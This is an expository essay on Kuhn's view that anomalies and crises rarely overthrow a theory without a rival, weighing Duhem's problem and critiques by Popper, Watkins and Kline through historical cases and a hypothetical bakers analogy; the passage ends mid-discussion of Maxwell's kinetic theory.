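# Anomalies, crisis and the need for a rival theory in Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions

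## What Kuhn meant by anomaly, crisis and paradigm

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists rarely abandon a theory just because facts contradict it. They tolerate the contradictions, lose confidence only when the failures become severe, and even then keep the theory until they have another to replace it. The book became one of the most cited academic works, and philosophers, historians and psychologists have argued over it ever since. Much of the argument is about whether people can find out that an accepted theory is false before anyone has thought of a different one.

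Kuhn (1922–1996) trained as a physicist at Harvard and came to history through teaching. In 1947 the university's president, James Conant, asked him to help prepare an undergraduate science course that used historical cases. While working on it, Kuhn read Aristotle's *Physics* and could not understand its account of motion. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)*, this was because he was reading with Newton's assumptions in mind, and the account suddenly made sense when he tried the categories of Aristotle's own time. Kuhn came to think that discarded theories were, as a whole, no less scientific than current ones.

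That conflicted with the familiar picture of science as cumulative, in which each generation adds facts, laws and methods, and the historian records who added what and which errors and superstitions slowed progress. Kuhn blamed this picture on textbooks, which present finished results in order to teach them. He thought trying to learn from them how research proceeds was like trying to learn a nation's culture from a tourist brochure.

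Kuhn also disagreed with the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted scientists to test their theories by trying to refute them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, Popper thought a single reproducible phenomenon that contradicts a theory is reason enough to reject it. Kuhn doubted that any experience refutes a theory in this way.

### Paradigms and puzzles

A paradigm here means the achievements, theory, methods and standards that a scientific community takes for granted in its research. Kuhn used the word loosely. Margaret Masterman, a sympathetic reader, counted at least twenty-two uses of it in the book, and in a postscript to the second edition of 1970 Kuhn reduced these to two. The broad use covers everything the members of a community share, and is what most people have in mind when they speak of a change of paradigm. The narrow use covers solved problems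 that students work through and later imitate, such as the motion of a ball on an inclined plane. Kuhn cared more about the narrow use, because it explained how scientists could agree on what counts as good work without agreeing on a set of rules.

A paradigm affects what scientists consider worth measuring, even when they study the same subject. In the eighteenth century most physicists followed Newton in taking light to be a stream of material particles, so they looked for the pressure that the particles ought to exert on solid bodies. Early supporters of the later wave theory had no such reason to look for it.

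Kuhn used the term "normal science" for research that extends a paradigm and solves its puzzles without questioning it. Most scientists do little else in their careers. They measure constants more exactly, bring predictions and observations closer together, and work out how the theory applies to cases its founders never addressed.

For Kuhn, a puzzle is a problem that scientists expect their paradigm to solve, so failure reflects on the scientist and not on the theory. He had jigsaws in mind. Someone who cannot finish a jigsaw does not normally conclude that the pieces don't fit. If the pieces came at random from two different boxes, there might be no solution, and the task would not be a puzzle. For the same reason, Kuhn did not count a cure for cancer as a puzzle. Scientists who call a failed prediction a puzzle are therefore already assuming that the theory is not at fault.

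### From anomaly to revolution

An anomaly is an observed fact that conflicts with what the accepted theory leads scientists to expect, or that the theory cannot explain. One of Kuhn's examples is the discovery of X-rays in 1895. Wilhelm Röntgen was doing a routine study of cathode rays, the rays given off inside a glass vacuum tube, when he noticed that a chemically coated screen some distance from his shielded apparatus was glowing. The glow was an anomaly because he had expected the screen to stay dark. Kuhn concluded from such cases that the more precise a paradigm is, the more readily its users can notice that something has gone wrong.

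Calling a result an anomaly does not imply that the theory is false, since the fault may lie in an instrument or a calculation. There is also no sharp line between an anomaly and an ordinary puzzle, because one scientist may treat a discrepancy as evidence against a theory while another treats it as unfinished work. Kuhn wrote that Copernicus saw evidence against Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy in discrepancies that most earlier astronomers had regarded as puzzles.

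A crisis is a period in which a community loses confidence that its paradigm can solve its own problems. Versions of the theory multiply, scientists begin to doubt solutions they had trusted, and some of them turn to philosophy. The mood can be bleak. A few months before Werner Heisenberg published the paper that led to a new quantum theory, the physicist Wolfgang Pauli told a friend that he wished he had been a movie comedian and had never heard of physics.

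Suppose that all the bakers on a street believe that warmth alone makes dough rise, by swelling the air inside it. Their paradigm is made up of that belief, the master's loaf they all learned to copy, and their habits in the kitchen. Their normal science is finding out how warm to keep each kind of flour, and for how long. When a loaf comes out flat, the neighbours ask the baker about draughts. They treat the flat loaf as a puzzle that the baker has failed to solve.

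Then someone leaves a bowl of dough in a cold cellar and finds it fully risen two days later. This is an anomaly, and for a while nobody minds it much. But suppose the best bakers on the street try to explain it and fail. One decides that kneading stores up warmth in the dough, another that cellars are warmer than they feel, and before long no two bakers agree on what the warmth theory claims. The bakers are now in crisis. A revolution follows if they come to accept that something alive in the dough gives off gas.

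Kuhn used "revolution" to mean an episode in which an incompatible new paradigm replaces an older one, in whole or in part. Besides adding yeast to what they knew, the bakers have to reinterpret their old results. They still think warmth matters, but now because it speeds up a living thing. Kuhn thought a revolution might involve a community of fewer than twenty-five people and go unnoticed by everyone else.

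Kuhn's sequence runs from normal science through anomaly and crisis to revolution, and then to a new period of normal science. In the first edition (1962), he wrote that every crisis ends with the appearance of a new candidate for paradigm. In the second (1970), he allowed that scientists may instead solve the problem by ordinary means, or set it aside for a later generation with better tools. He also conceded in the postscript that a crisis is only the usual prelude to a revolution and that revolutions can come about in other ways, though he thought they seldom did. These concessions make the scheme more believable but harder to test, because a single revolution without a crisis no longer counts against it.

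### The Duhem problem

Why should a contrary fact not settle the matter at once? Part of the answer is a point of logic that is older than Kuhn's book. The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, observed that nobody derives a prediction from a theory alone. A physicist also needs auxiliary assumptions: further assumptions about instruments, conditions or other theories. Write T for the theory, A₁ to Aₙ for the auxiliary assumptions and O for the predicted observation. The reasoning then runs:

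> If T and A₁ and A₂ … and Aₙ are all true, then O.
>
> O is false.
>
> Therefore at least one of T, A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ is false.

The argument does not establish which premise is false. In the bakers' case, T is the belief that warmth alone makes dough rise. The auxiliary assumptions are that the cellar stayed cold, that the dough had not begun to rise before it went down there, and that nobody brought it upstairs in between. O is flat dough. The dough is not flat, so at least one premise is false, but the bakers can keep the warmth theory without contradiction by doubting that the cellar stayed cold.

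Duhem's example was an experiment that many physicists regarded as decisive. The particle theory of light developed by Newton and his successors implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured the speeds and found the opposite. Duhem replied that the result counted against the whole group of propositions behind the prediction, including assumptions about how water and air act on the particles. A physicist determined to keep the idea that light consists of particles could have changed those assumptions instead. Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to infer the location of an illness from symptoms that affect the whole body, and contrasted both with a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

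The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* compares two episodes in astronomy that show the practical difficulty. In both, astronomers reasonably blamed an auxiliary assumption instead of Newton's theory. When Uranus strayed from the orbit calculated with that theory, they gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. They calculated where an eighth would have to be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the calculations, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, between Mercury and the sun. Vulcan did not exist, and the discrepancy had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general theory of relativity.

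Duhem's argument concerns only what follows by deduction, and it does not make every way of placing the blame equally sensible. The bakers can put a thermometer in the cellar. They would then be relying on the thermometer, but at some point it becomes silly to keep doubting thermometers, and Duhem himself trusted physicists' good sense to recognise such points. The argument also does not involve a rival, meaning a different theory of the same subject matter that could replace the accepted one. It explains why logic allows scientists to keep a theory in the face of an anomaly, but not whether they usually do, or whether they need a rival before they can stop.

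### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Writers on Kuhn often run together several claims about anomalies and rivals. It helps to keep four of them apart:

- The tolerance claim: scientists live with anomalies and do not treat them as refutations.
- The crisis claim: a crisis normally comes before a change of paradigm.
- The replacement claim: scientists reject a theory only when they accept a rival in its place.
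- The recognition claim: people see that some facts count against a theory only after a rival exists.

Kuhn argued for the claims about tolerance, crisis and replacement. The claim about recognition owes more to Paul Feyerabend, his colleague at Berkeley, who held in *Against Method* that no one can establish that a decisive fact is relevant, or that it refutes a theory, without the help of other theories.

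None of these claims implies the next. Suppose a historian reads the bakers' diaries and finds that they mention risen dough in cold cellars for thirty years without alarm. Then a brewer moves in and explains yeast, and the whole street accepts the explanation within a month. The historian should accept the tolerance claim for this street but reject the crisis claim, because nobody had lost confidence before the brewer came.

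Now change the diaries. The bakers quarrel for years about the cellar and finally agree that warmth alone does not raise dough and that they have no idea what does. They go on baking by habit, and the brewer turns up ten years later. A crisis did come before the change of paradigm, but the bakers had rejected the old theory with nothing to replace it, so here the replacement claim is false. (Kuhn would have answered that people who give up one paradigm without taking up another have stopped doing science. Whether that is a discovery about scientists or a decision about how to use the word is open to argument.)

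In another version, the bakers hold on to the warmth theory until they hear about yeast, as the replacement claim requires. But from the start they have kept a list of objections to the theory, with the cellar at the top. The recognition claim fails for everything on the list, because the bakers saw those problems without a rival theory. It might still hold for something not on the list, such as the faint smell of beer from rising dough. Every baker on the street knows the smell, but none of them connects it with rising until the brewer explains where the gas comes from.

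In Kuhn's sequence, scientists notice anomalies first and look for a new theory because of them. The recognition claim is that facts are seen as difficulties only after a rival theory appears. Anyone who accepts Kuhn's sequence can apply this claim to some facts but not all, because if it held for all facts, no crisis could start in the way he described. Kuhn wrote that scientists often do not see phenomena that fail to fit the paradigm, but he also wrote that a precise paradigm makes anomalies visible.

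If only the replacement claim is true, a community without a rival theory may go on using a false one, but its members can know where it fails and be careful there. If the recognition claim is also true, they will miss some of the theory's failures and have no way of telling how many. A community cannot always produce a rival when it needs one, so a false theory may go unexposed.

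## Kuhn's case that anomalies alone do not overthrow a theory

Duhem argued that logic permits scientists to keep a theory after a failed prediction. Kuhn argued that they have to do so all the time, because every theory fails somewhere. Newton ignored the planets' pull on one another when he derived the laws of planetary motion, and he treated a pendulum's bob as a single point to define the pendulum's length. Nobody could expect such approximations to match observation exactly, and many of Europe's best mathematicians worked on improving the match through the eighteenth century and into the nineteenth. Kuhn wrote that some people questioned Newton's work, but none did so because of its limited agreement with observation.

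Kuhn thought a theory without anomalies would be of little use to researchers. The few theories that seemed to solve all their problems, such as geometric optics, which treats light as rays, soon stopped producing research and became tools for engineers. A working science therefore always has some discrepancies. Scientists eventually resolve most of them, often in ways nobody could have foreseen, and anyone who stopped to examine each one would get little done.

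### Three discrepancies in Newton's physics

In the chapter *The Response to Crisis*, Kuhn gave three examples of discrepancies that physicists knew about and tolerated for a long time. They concern the moon, the speed of sound and the planet Mercury.

The moon's path around the earth is roughly an ellipse, and its nearest point to the earth, the perigee, completes a circuit around the earth in about nine years. Newton could account for only half of this motion. According to *Une breve histoire de la mecanique celeste I* (2022), calculations from his theory turned the ellipse by 1°31′28″ for each revolution of the moon, which makes a circuit of eighteen years. Kuhn wrote that the discrepancy lasted sixty years. Some people occasionally proposed modifying Newton's inverse square law, by which gravity weakens with the square of the distance, but in Kuhn's account no one took these proposals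 very seriously. In 1750 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut showed that the mistake was in the mathematics and that the theory could stand.

*The 18th-century battle over lunar motion* (Bodenmann 2010) recounts that Clairaut himself was among those who proposed changing Newton's law, at a public meeting of the Paris Academy of Sciences in November 1747. After repeatedly calculating the eighteen-year period, he concluded that the formula needed another term, which would make a large difference at short distances, such as that between the earth and the moon, and almost none at long ones. Leonhard Euler had told the Berlin academy in June that the law needed correcting, but he objected that Clairaut's version would give the wrong orbit for Mercury. Their rival Jean d'Alembert suggested that a magnetic force was also acting on the moon.

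Clairaut withdrew his proposal in May 1749 after finding that some small terms he had neglected were large enough to matter. Once he included them, the inverse square law gave the right motion. Whewell, in *Sequel to the Epoch of Newton*, part of the nineteenth-century history that Kuhn cited for the episode, added that Clairaut discovered this only while tracing the consequences of his own modified law. If so, working with an alternative to Newton's law helped Clairaut to vindicate it. Even so, in April 1750 Murdocke, in *Of the mean motion of the moon's apogee*, complained that people still regarded Newton's propositions on the subject as mathematical fictions. Euler continued to think the law needed correcting until he could check Clairaut's calculations in 1751.

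So Kuhn was wrong to say that nobody took the proposals seriously, and that no one questioned Newton's work because it disagreed with observation. The figure of sixty years also exaggerates how patient people were, because mathematicians could not write the problem as differential equations until about 1740. Within ten years, some of the best of them were ready to change the law. But they wanted to amend Newton's theory and keep the rest of it, and Clairaut and d'Alembert each proposed a specific addition.

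The discrepancy in the speed of sound lasted much longer. Acoustics Today (2009) gives Newton's calculated speed as 968 feet per second in the first edition of his *Principia* (1687) and 979 in the third (1726), when good measurements gave 1,142. Newton tried to make up the difference by allowing for the size of the solid particles in air and for the vapours mixed with it. Whewell, in *Problem of the Propagation of Sound*, judged none of Newton's explanations adequate.

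Pierre-Simon Laplace published the solution in 1816. A sound wave compresses the air it passes through, and compression warms air. The vibrations are so fast that the heat has no time to spread, so the air pushes back harder than it would at a steady temperature, and the sound travels faster. Laplace, in *On the Speed of Sound in Air and Water*, stated the correction as:

> actual speed = Newton's speed × √(c₁ / c₂)

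Here c₁ is the heat needed to warm a quantity of air by one degree when it is free to expand, and c₂ is the heat needed when its volume is fixed. At six degrees Newton's formula gave 282 metres per second, about a sixth less than the measured 337. Laplace used a value of 1.5 for the ratio c₁/c₂, taken from two physicists' measurements of the heat of gases, and obtained about 345. Whewell reported in *History of Acoustics* that more exact experiments later confirmed the correction. The error was in an auxiliary assumption about temperature, not in Newton's laws of motion. Kuhn pointed out that the experiments that exposed it had a different purpose.

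In Mercury's case, the theory was at fault. The point in the planet's orbit nearest the sun advances about 43 seconds of arc (roughly an eightieth of a degree) more per century than Newton's theory predicts. Kuhn noted that this discrepancy, which general relativity removed, had played no part in creating the crisis that led to Einstein's work.

The largest of these discrepancies, a factor of two, came from an incomplete calculation, and only the smallest counted against the theory. Anyone who rejected theories whenever a prediction failed badly would have given up Newton's law of gravity in 1747 because of that incomplete calculation, while ignoring small discrepancies would have meant keeping the law in spite of Mercury. These cases are good evidence for the tolerance claim and for the view that tolerance was sensible. But physicists recognised all three discrepancies without the help of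 a rival theory, so the recognition claim is false of these cases.

### How an anomaly becomes urgent

Kuhn doubted that there was a general explanation of why some anomalies cause a crisis when physicists could live with discrepancies like these, but he described several circumstances that can make an anomaly urgent, usually in combination. It may call a fundamental principle into question. It may interfere with something practical, as errors in astronomy did with the calendar before Copernicus. New techniques may make it harder to dismiss, as happened with the weight that metals gain on roasting once chemists learned to collect gases. Or it may have lasted too long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the example of an anomaly that casts doubt on a widely used piece of equipment, so that scientists cannot go on with their ordinary work until they have dealt with it.

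Kuhn's example of an anomaly that touched a fundamental principle comes from nineteenth-century physics. Physicists who accepted the wave theory of light supposed that the waves travelled through an ether, a mechanical medium filling space. They expected the earth to be drifting through the ether and built special equipment to detect the drift, but found none. For decades this worried few people, because theorists could explain the result by assuming that moving bodies drag some of the ether along. Then physicists gradually accepted James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, and found it very difficult to fit ether drag into the theory. A series of earlier observations became anomalous, and by the 1890s there was a crisis.

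This comes close to the recognition claim, since a new theory turned results that physicists had already explained into anomalies. But Maxwell's theory was not a rival to Newton's mechanics, and Maxwell himself believed the two were compatible. So a theory can make old facts look like problems for another theory without being a candidate to replace it.

Kuhn's list of circumstances is better for describing past crises than for predicting them. The problem of the moon's perigee seems to meet most of its conditions. It called the law of gravity into question, had lasted for sixty years, and mattered in practice because navigators hoped to find their longitude at sea from accurate tables of the moon. Yet Kuhn treated it as a case without a crisis. He might have answered that he never meant his examples as a rule, and he did write that they were "scarcely prescriptive". But without a rule, a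 historian who knows that a revolution followed can always find something that made the anomaly serious.

When an anomaly becomes urgent, more and more of the leading people in the field work on it. Their early attempts keep closely to the accepted rules, and versions of the theory begin to multiply only after those attempts fail. Some scientists try to pinpoint where the rules break down, or look for experiments that would make the failure more striking. Others try things almost at random, or propose speculative theories that they can drop without much regret.

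Kuhn thought this kind of work also led to discoveries. When Étienne Malus found that reflection can polarise light, he had just begun a prize essay on double refraction, in which a crystal splits a ray in two. Everyone in optics knew the study of double refraction was in a poor state.

Scientists seldom say openly that their field is in crisis, and a new theory may appear when the crisis is still barely noticeable. Kuhn admitted that when Thomas Young first published on the wave theory of light, the trouble in optics was at such an early stage that it would have been almost unnoticeable if it had not grown into an international scandal within ten years. This is a problem for Kuhn's claim that crises precede revolutions, because if such a slight difficulty can count as the start of a crisis, it is hard to see what would count as a revolution without one.

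For Kuhn, a crisis can end in three ways: scientists solve the problem by ordinary means, they put it aside, or a new candidate for paradigm emerges. Only the third threatens the old theory, so even a crisis cannot overthrow a theory by itself.

### Why Kuhn thought a theory needs a replacement

Kuhn stated the replacement claim in two ways on the same page, and they are not equivalent. He wrote that scientists declare a theory invalid "only if an alternate candidate is available to take its place", and also that the decision to reject one paradigm is always at the same time a decision to accept another. Under the first version, but not the second, a physicist who had considered an available rival could conclude that the old theory is false and remain undecided about the new one. Most of Kuhn's examples concern whole communities that changed from one theory to another, so they give little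 evidence for one version over the other.

Kuhn's first reason was that historians had found no process resembling the textbook picture, in which scientists compare a theory with nature and discard it because it does not fit. During normal science, he argued, scientists are not testing the theory. He compared them to a chess player working on a set problem, trying one move after another. A failed move does not test the rules of chess. In his account, scientists test the paradigm only after a crisis has produced a competitor, and they then compare both theories with nature and with each other.

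An available alternative is not enough to overthrow a theory either. Aristarchus proposed a sun-centred astronomy in the third century BC, but according to Kuhn the earth-centred system then had no problems that the proposal could have solved. He compared science with manufacturing, where retooling is expensive and a sensible owner puts it off until it is needed.

Kuhn's other reason was that nobody can do research without some paradigm, so he thought that anyone who drops one without a substitute has left science. He said that colleagues will see such a person as the carpenter who blames his tools. The example of the bakers in the previous section makes this plausible. Suppose one of them decides that warmth does not raise dough and has no other idea of what does. She can go on baking, but she has no particular reason to vary the flour rather than the water, or to measure anything at all,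 so it is hard to say what her next experiment should be.

This argument makes the replacement claim true partly by definition, and Kuhn knew it. He predicted that anyone who accepted his account of science would come to see the claim as a tautology, much as Newtonians treat Newton's second law as a statement that no observation could refute. He also applied the claim to his own book. His historical examples were anomalies for the philosophers' theory of falsification, and he expected its defenders to adjust their theory, as scientists do. The examples could seriously weaken that theory only if they helped bring about a different account of science. Kuhn was consistent in applying the claim to his own work, but no counterexample can refute a claim that is true by definition.

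The third argument is a dilemma for Popper. If every failure to fit the facts is a reason to reject a theory, scientists ought to reject all theories at all times, because none fits perfectly. If only a severe failure is a reason, Popper's followers need some measure of how severe it has to be, and Kuhn expected them to run into the same difficulties as the philosophers who try to calculate how probable a theory is given the evidence.

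Kuhn saw difficulties in judging a theory against possibilities that nobody has thought of. One proposal was to compare the theory with every other theory that anyone might imagine to fit the same data. Another was to imagine all the tests that it might have to pass. Kuhn argued that people can only construct such lists from within an existing tradition, so the lists will leave things out. In practice scientists choose the best of the theories they have, and Kuhn compared this to natural selection, which picks the most viable of the actual alternatives. He thought it pointless to ask whether they would have chosen differently if someone had thought of another theory. Similarly, he thought that the question of how well a single theory fits the facts has no precise answer, but that it makes a great deal of sense to ask which of two theories fits them better.

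The first half of the dilemma is convincing, as the case of the moon's perigee shows. The second half is only a prediction that nobody will find a satisfactory measure. Even if that prediction is right, people often make reliable judgments without an exact measure. A landlord can tell that a roof no longer keeps out the rain without knowing exactly how many leaks make a roof bad. Kuhn's dilemma does not settle whether scientists can judge a theory in this way, which depends on the particular case.

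Kuhn claimed that scientists keep using a theory until they have another. This claim is about giving a theory up, which is different from ceasing to believe it. Kuhn described a scientist in a crisis, with no new theory yet, who is "now aware" that the accepted rules "cannot be quite right" and who pushes them harder than ever to find out where they fail. This scientist has already concluded that something in the theory is false. So even if Kuhn is right, scientists may know well before they have a replacement that they should not trust the current theory everywhere.

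### The use of stubbornness

Kuhn thought that scientists' reluctance to give up a theory helped them find out what was wrong with it. Only people who trust a theory will build special equipment to measure what it predicts, and only people who know exactly what to expect will notice a small deviation. This reluctance also keeps trivial problems from distracting scientists, so an anomaly that does lead to a change of theory has first reached the centre of what they know.

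In the eighteenth century, some experimenters measured electrical attraction with ordinary pan balances and got results that were neither simple nor consistent. They had no theory from which to predict the figures, so the results did not count against any theory and, according to Kuhn, remained "mere facts". Charles Coulomb found a simple law with equipment designed for the purpose, because he already assumed that every particle of electric fluid acts on every other at a distance. Nobody could see what the earlier measurements had shown until that theory was available.

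Kuhn does support something like the recognition claim in the chapter *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*, where he wrote that a new kind of fact is "not quite a scientific fact at all" until scientists have adjusted their theory to it. He illustrated this with an experiment in which people took trick playing cards for ordinary ones. He also mentioned the colours produced by scratches and by thick plates of glass, which people had often seen before the wave theory of light but had put down to familiar effects. In these cases people saw the evidence without knowing it was a problem, whereas astronomers knew that the moon and Mercury posed one. The difference seems to be that the astronomers had an exact prediction to compare with their observations. This would explain how Kuhn could hold both that a paradigm hides anomalies and that it reveals them.

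In the postscript, Kuhn gave a second defence of stubbornness, which depends on some scientists being less stubborn than others. Scientists share values such as accuracy and consistency but apply them differently. Einstein found the inconsistencies of early quantum theory intolerable, while Niels Bohr expected physicists to work them out by normal means. Kuhn thought this disagreement might be useful because it spreads the risk across the community. Most anomalies turn out to be harmless and most new theories wrong, so science would stop if everyone treated every anomaly as a crisis. But there would be few or no revolutions if nobody ever did.

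The quarrel over the moon fits this argument better than it fits Kuhn's own account of the quarrel. The naturalist Buffon defended the inverse square law on metaphysical grounds, and Bodenmann reports another historian's judgment that he contributed nothing to the mathematics that settled the matter. Clairaut took the risk of proposing a different law, and he also found the missing terms. But the argument needs a community whose members judge differently. If they have all learned to regard the same discrepancies as unimportant, nobody will take the risk. Kuhn's account of scientific training gives some reason to think that this could happen, since he wrote that students accept theories on the authority of teachers and textbooks.

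### The revision of 1969

In 1962 Kuhn called the historical evidence "entirely unequivocal" that scientists must be deeply aware of anomalies before they accept a change of theory, and he began his chapter on the response to crisis by assuming that crises are a necessary condition for new theories. In his 1969 postscript he weakened this claim, calling crises the "usual prelude", and insisted that nothing important in his argument depended on their being more than that.

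Kuhn also added that a crisis need not start in the community that goes through it. Scientists in one field may develop a new instrument, such as the electron microscope, or new laws, such as Maxwell's, that cause a crisis in another field when it adopts them. A community that has become comfortable with its own anomalies may therefore still have to face them because of work in another field.

Kuhn's concession that crises usually, but not always, precede revolutions may matter more than he thought. He still described crisis as a self-correcting mechanism which ensures that the rigidity of normal science will not go unchallenged for ever, but a mechanism that only usually operates cannot ensure this. If some revolutions happen without a crisis, something else must have persuaded those scientists to change their minds, and the obvious candidate is an attractive new theory. The crisis claim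 is then a generalisation about how often crises come first, and historians can check it only if they can identify a crisis without knowing what came after it. The concession doesn't affect Kuhn's claim that scientists abandon a theory only when they have a replacement. That claim becomes more important, because without a crisis, scientists may need a rival theory to see that their own is failing.

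## The case that a theory can be rejected with nothing to replace it

In July 1965 Kuhn defended his account at a colloquium in London, with Popper as chair. He argued that a field becomes a science when its members stop debating fundamentals and start solving puzzles. Several critics replied in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, edited by Lakatos and Musgrave (1970). Popper and his follower John Watkins objected mainly to the idea that uncritical research is normal and healthy. Imre Lakatos instead revised Popper's view so that scientists judge a theory against its rivals. The philosopher David Kline later attacked the replacement claim directly.

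### Popper and Watkins on uncritical research

Popper and Watkins both accepted much of the tolerance claim. In "Normal Science and its Dangers", Popper agreed that normal science exists and admitted that he had been only dimly aware of how it differs from revolutionary research. He also thought that scientists need some dogmatism, because if they give in to criticism too easily they will never find out how powerful their theories are. Watkins agreed in "Against 'Normal Science'", but added that such dogmatism is healthy only while other people feel free to criticise the theory.

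They disliked the idea of a whole community taking its theory for granted. Popper called Kuhn's normal scientist "a person one ought to be sorry for", someone who has learned a technique without asking why it works. He remembered the physicist Philipp Frank complaining, in about 1933, of engineering students who wanted only facts they could apply with a good conscience and were uneasy with any theory that was not generally accepted. Popper thought this attitude would endanger science and even civilisation if it became normal.

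Watkins compared the normal scientist to a theologian who finds two biblical passages that seem inconsistent. The theologian accepts as doctrine that the Bible contains no inconsistencies, so the only task is to find a reading that reconciles the passages. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since Kuhn thought that puzzle-solving eventually exposes where a theory fails. But Watkins also pointed out that Kuhn never said how much failure is too much, so historians can identify an intolerable amount only in hindsight.

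Most of this concerns how scientists ought to behave, so Kuhn could still be right about how they do behave. Popper disputed that too. He argued that at least three kinds of theory of matter had competed since antiquity: those that treat matter as continuous, those that treat it as made of atoms, and those that try to combine the two. If he was right, scientists often have a rival theory available. That counts against the idea that one paradigm normally dominates a field, but it doesn't show that anyone rejects a theory when no rival exists.

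Popper's favourite examples of severe tests do not show a theory being rejected with nothing to replace it. Kuhn observed that such tests usually follow a crisis or the appearance of a competitor. For instance, the astronomers who measured the bending of starlight during the eclipse of 1919 already had Einstein's theory to compare with Newton's.

Watkins came closer to the replacement claim with an argument about how new paradigms begin. He attributed three theses to Kuhn:

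- A paradigm has a monopoly on a scientist's thinking.
- A scientist passes from one paradigm to the next with little or no interval.
- The new paradigm is incompatible with the old.

Together these claims imply that the inventors of a new paradigm must adopt it the moment they invent it, and that it must already be complete enough to win over someone who was thinking quite differently the day before. Watkins found this barely credible. His counterexample was the inverse square law, whose slow development Duhem had traced from Aristotle through Copernicus and Kepler to Robert Hooke.

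Watkins kept the thesis about incompatibility and attacked the other two together, because he thought they "hang together". But a physicist could consider a rival for years while still working with the old theory, and drop the old theory only when the rival was ready. The old theory would then have no monopoly on the physicist's thinking, but there would be no interval without a theory, so the replacement claim would still be true. Watkins makes a good case that scientists can think critically about a theory they still use, but he doesn't show that they abandon one with nothing to put in its place.

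### Kline's argument

Kline (1988), in *On The Intertheoretic Competition Hypothesis*, examined the stronger of Kuhn's two versions of the replacement claim, that nobody can reject a theory without accepting an alternative. He said that nearly all recent philosophers who wrote about testing assumed it, but that a sustained argument for it was hard to find. He noted with some surprise that Popper had claimed to have thought of it before Kuhn.

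Kline began with Kuhn's dilemma for Popper. Its second half, about how severe a failure has to be, works only if we also assume that nobody can tell severe failures from harmless ones without a measure of how far a result falsifies a theory, and that no such measure can succeed. Kuhn said very little to support either assumption.

Kline therefore suspected that Kuhn was really relying on the Duhem problem, which implies that no failure is ever severe enough to prove a theory false.

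To see how much follows from this, Kline returned to an older dispute between the philosophers Adolf Grünbaum and Larry Laudan. Grünbaum had argued that scientists can sometimes establish the auxiliary assumptions and so refute a theory in isolation. Laudan replied in 1965 that an assumption may be very probable without being known to be true, so logic never forces anyone to give up the theory. But he allowed that Grünbaum's experiment might lead a rational person to stop advocating the theory.

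Kline accepted Duhem's argument that nobody can conclusively falsify a theory, but replied that this rules out rejecting a theory without a rival only if rejection requires conclusive falsification. Neither Kuhn nor anyone else had argued that it does. Kline asked why scientists should not reject a theory when the auxiliary assumptions are extremely probable.

A little probability theory shows what this weaker standard requires. After a failed prediction, the theory T and its auxiliary assumptions cannot all be true. If T is true, at least one of the assumptions is false, so T cannot be more probable than that:

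> P(T, given the failure) ≤ P(at least one auxiliary assumption is false, given the failure)

Suppose the bakers have found the risen dough in the cellar and are still 99 per cent sure that the cellar stayed cold and nobody interfered with the bowl. They can then work out, without another theory of dough, that the warmth theory has at most a one per cent chance of being true.

Rejecting a theory this way is harder in practice for two reasons. The bakers have to rely on how confident they are in their assumptions after the failure, and someone who began by trusting the warmth theory more than the thermometer may reasonably end up doubting the thermometer. The number of assumptions also matters. If there are ten, each with a one per cent chance of being false, the theory could still have a nearly ten per cent chance of being true. Kline's weaker kind of rejection is therefore possible mainly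 where people can check the auxiliary assumptions separately and thoroughly.

Kline also considered why Kuhn might have demanded conclusive proof. Perhaps Kuhn thought that nobody can distinguish degrees of probability, but Laudan's concession implies that people can. Perhaps he thought that a rejection must be permanent, but his own account lets scientists return to a theory they have dropped. Or he may have thought that rejecting a theory means no longer using it, and that only proof of falsehood could justify so drastic a step. Kline answered that even proof would not require people to stop using a theory, because they can know that it is false and that it still solves certain problems. Physicists have rejected classical mechanics but still use it more often than the theories that replaced it.

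### Kline's cases

Kline used his cases about hypotheses to show that the replacement claim cannot apply to everything scientists believe. When Ignaz Semmelweis investigated deaths from childbed fever, he ruled out one suggested cause after another without each time accepting another in its place.

Kline described another case in more detail. It had been common knowledge since about 1820 that the spectrum of sunlight contains dark lines. The Scottish physicist David Brewster and the astronomer John Herschel thought that gases in the sun's atmosphere absorb the missing light. In 1835 James Forbes, a physicist in Edinburgh, worked out a test. Light from the edge of the sun's disc crosses more of the atmosphere than light from the middle, so it should have more and broader dark lines. Forbes looked during an eclipse in 1836, saw no difference, and concluded that the absorption account was wrong.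 Brewster repeated the work and agreed, both about the absorption account and that nobody had a satisfactory explanation of the lines, which remained true until Gustav Kirchhoff explained them in 1859.

These scientists rejected an account with nothing to replace it. But Kline did not mention that Kirchhoff, too, explained the lines by absorption in the sun's atmosphere. Forbes had blamed the wrong premise, and one of the auxiliary assumptions behind his prediction must have been false. The case is good evidence that scientists can reject an idea without a rival, but it also illustrates why Kuhn thought they should be slow to do so.

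Kline accepted that a defender of Kuhn would dismiss such cases as involving mere hypotheses, so he added two that concern theories. One is Isaac Newton's prism experiment, in which sunlight formed an oblong image instead of the circular one predicted by the accepted laws of refraction. Newton looked for assumptions that might explain the shape when added to those laws. He also showed that more accurate measurements would not make the laws fit the result any better.

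This deals carefully with the Duhem problem, but it is a weak counterexample to the replacement claim. When Newton published the experiment in 1672, he included his own explanation, that sunlight is a mixture of rays which the prism bends by different amounts. It is also doubtful that the older laws belonged to a paradigm, because Kuhn held that there was no generally accepted view of the nature of light before Newton's.

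The other case is better. James Clerk Maxwell worked on the kinetic theory, which treats a gas as a crowd of moving molecules. From it he could calculate the ratio of a gas's two specific heats, the same ratio c₁/c₂ that Laplace needed for the speed of sound:

> c₁ / c₂ = 1 + 2/f

Here f is the number of independent ways in which a molecule can take up energy. A rigid body has six, because it can travel in three directions and turn about three axes, which gives a ratio of about 1.33. The measured ratio for air is about 1.4. Giving the molecule moving parts, the natural remedy, increases f and makes the ratio even smaller.

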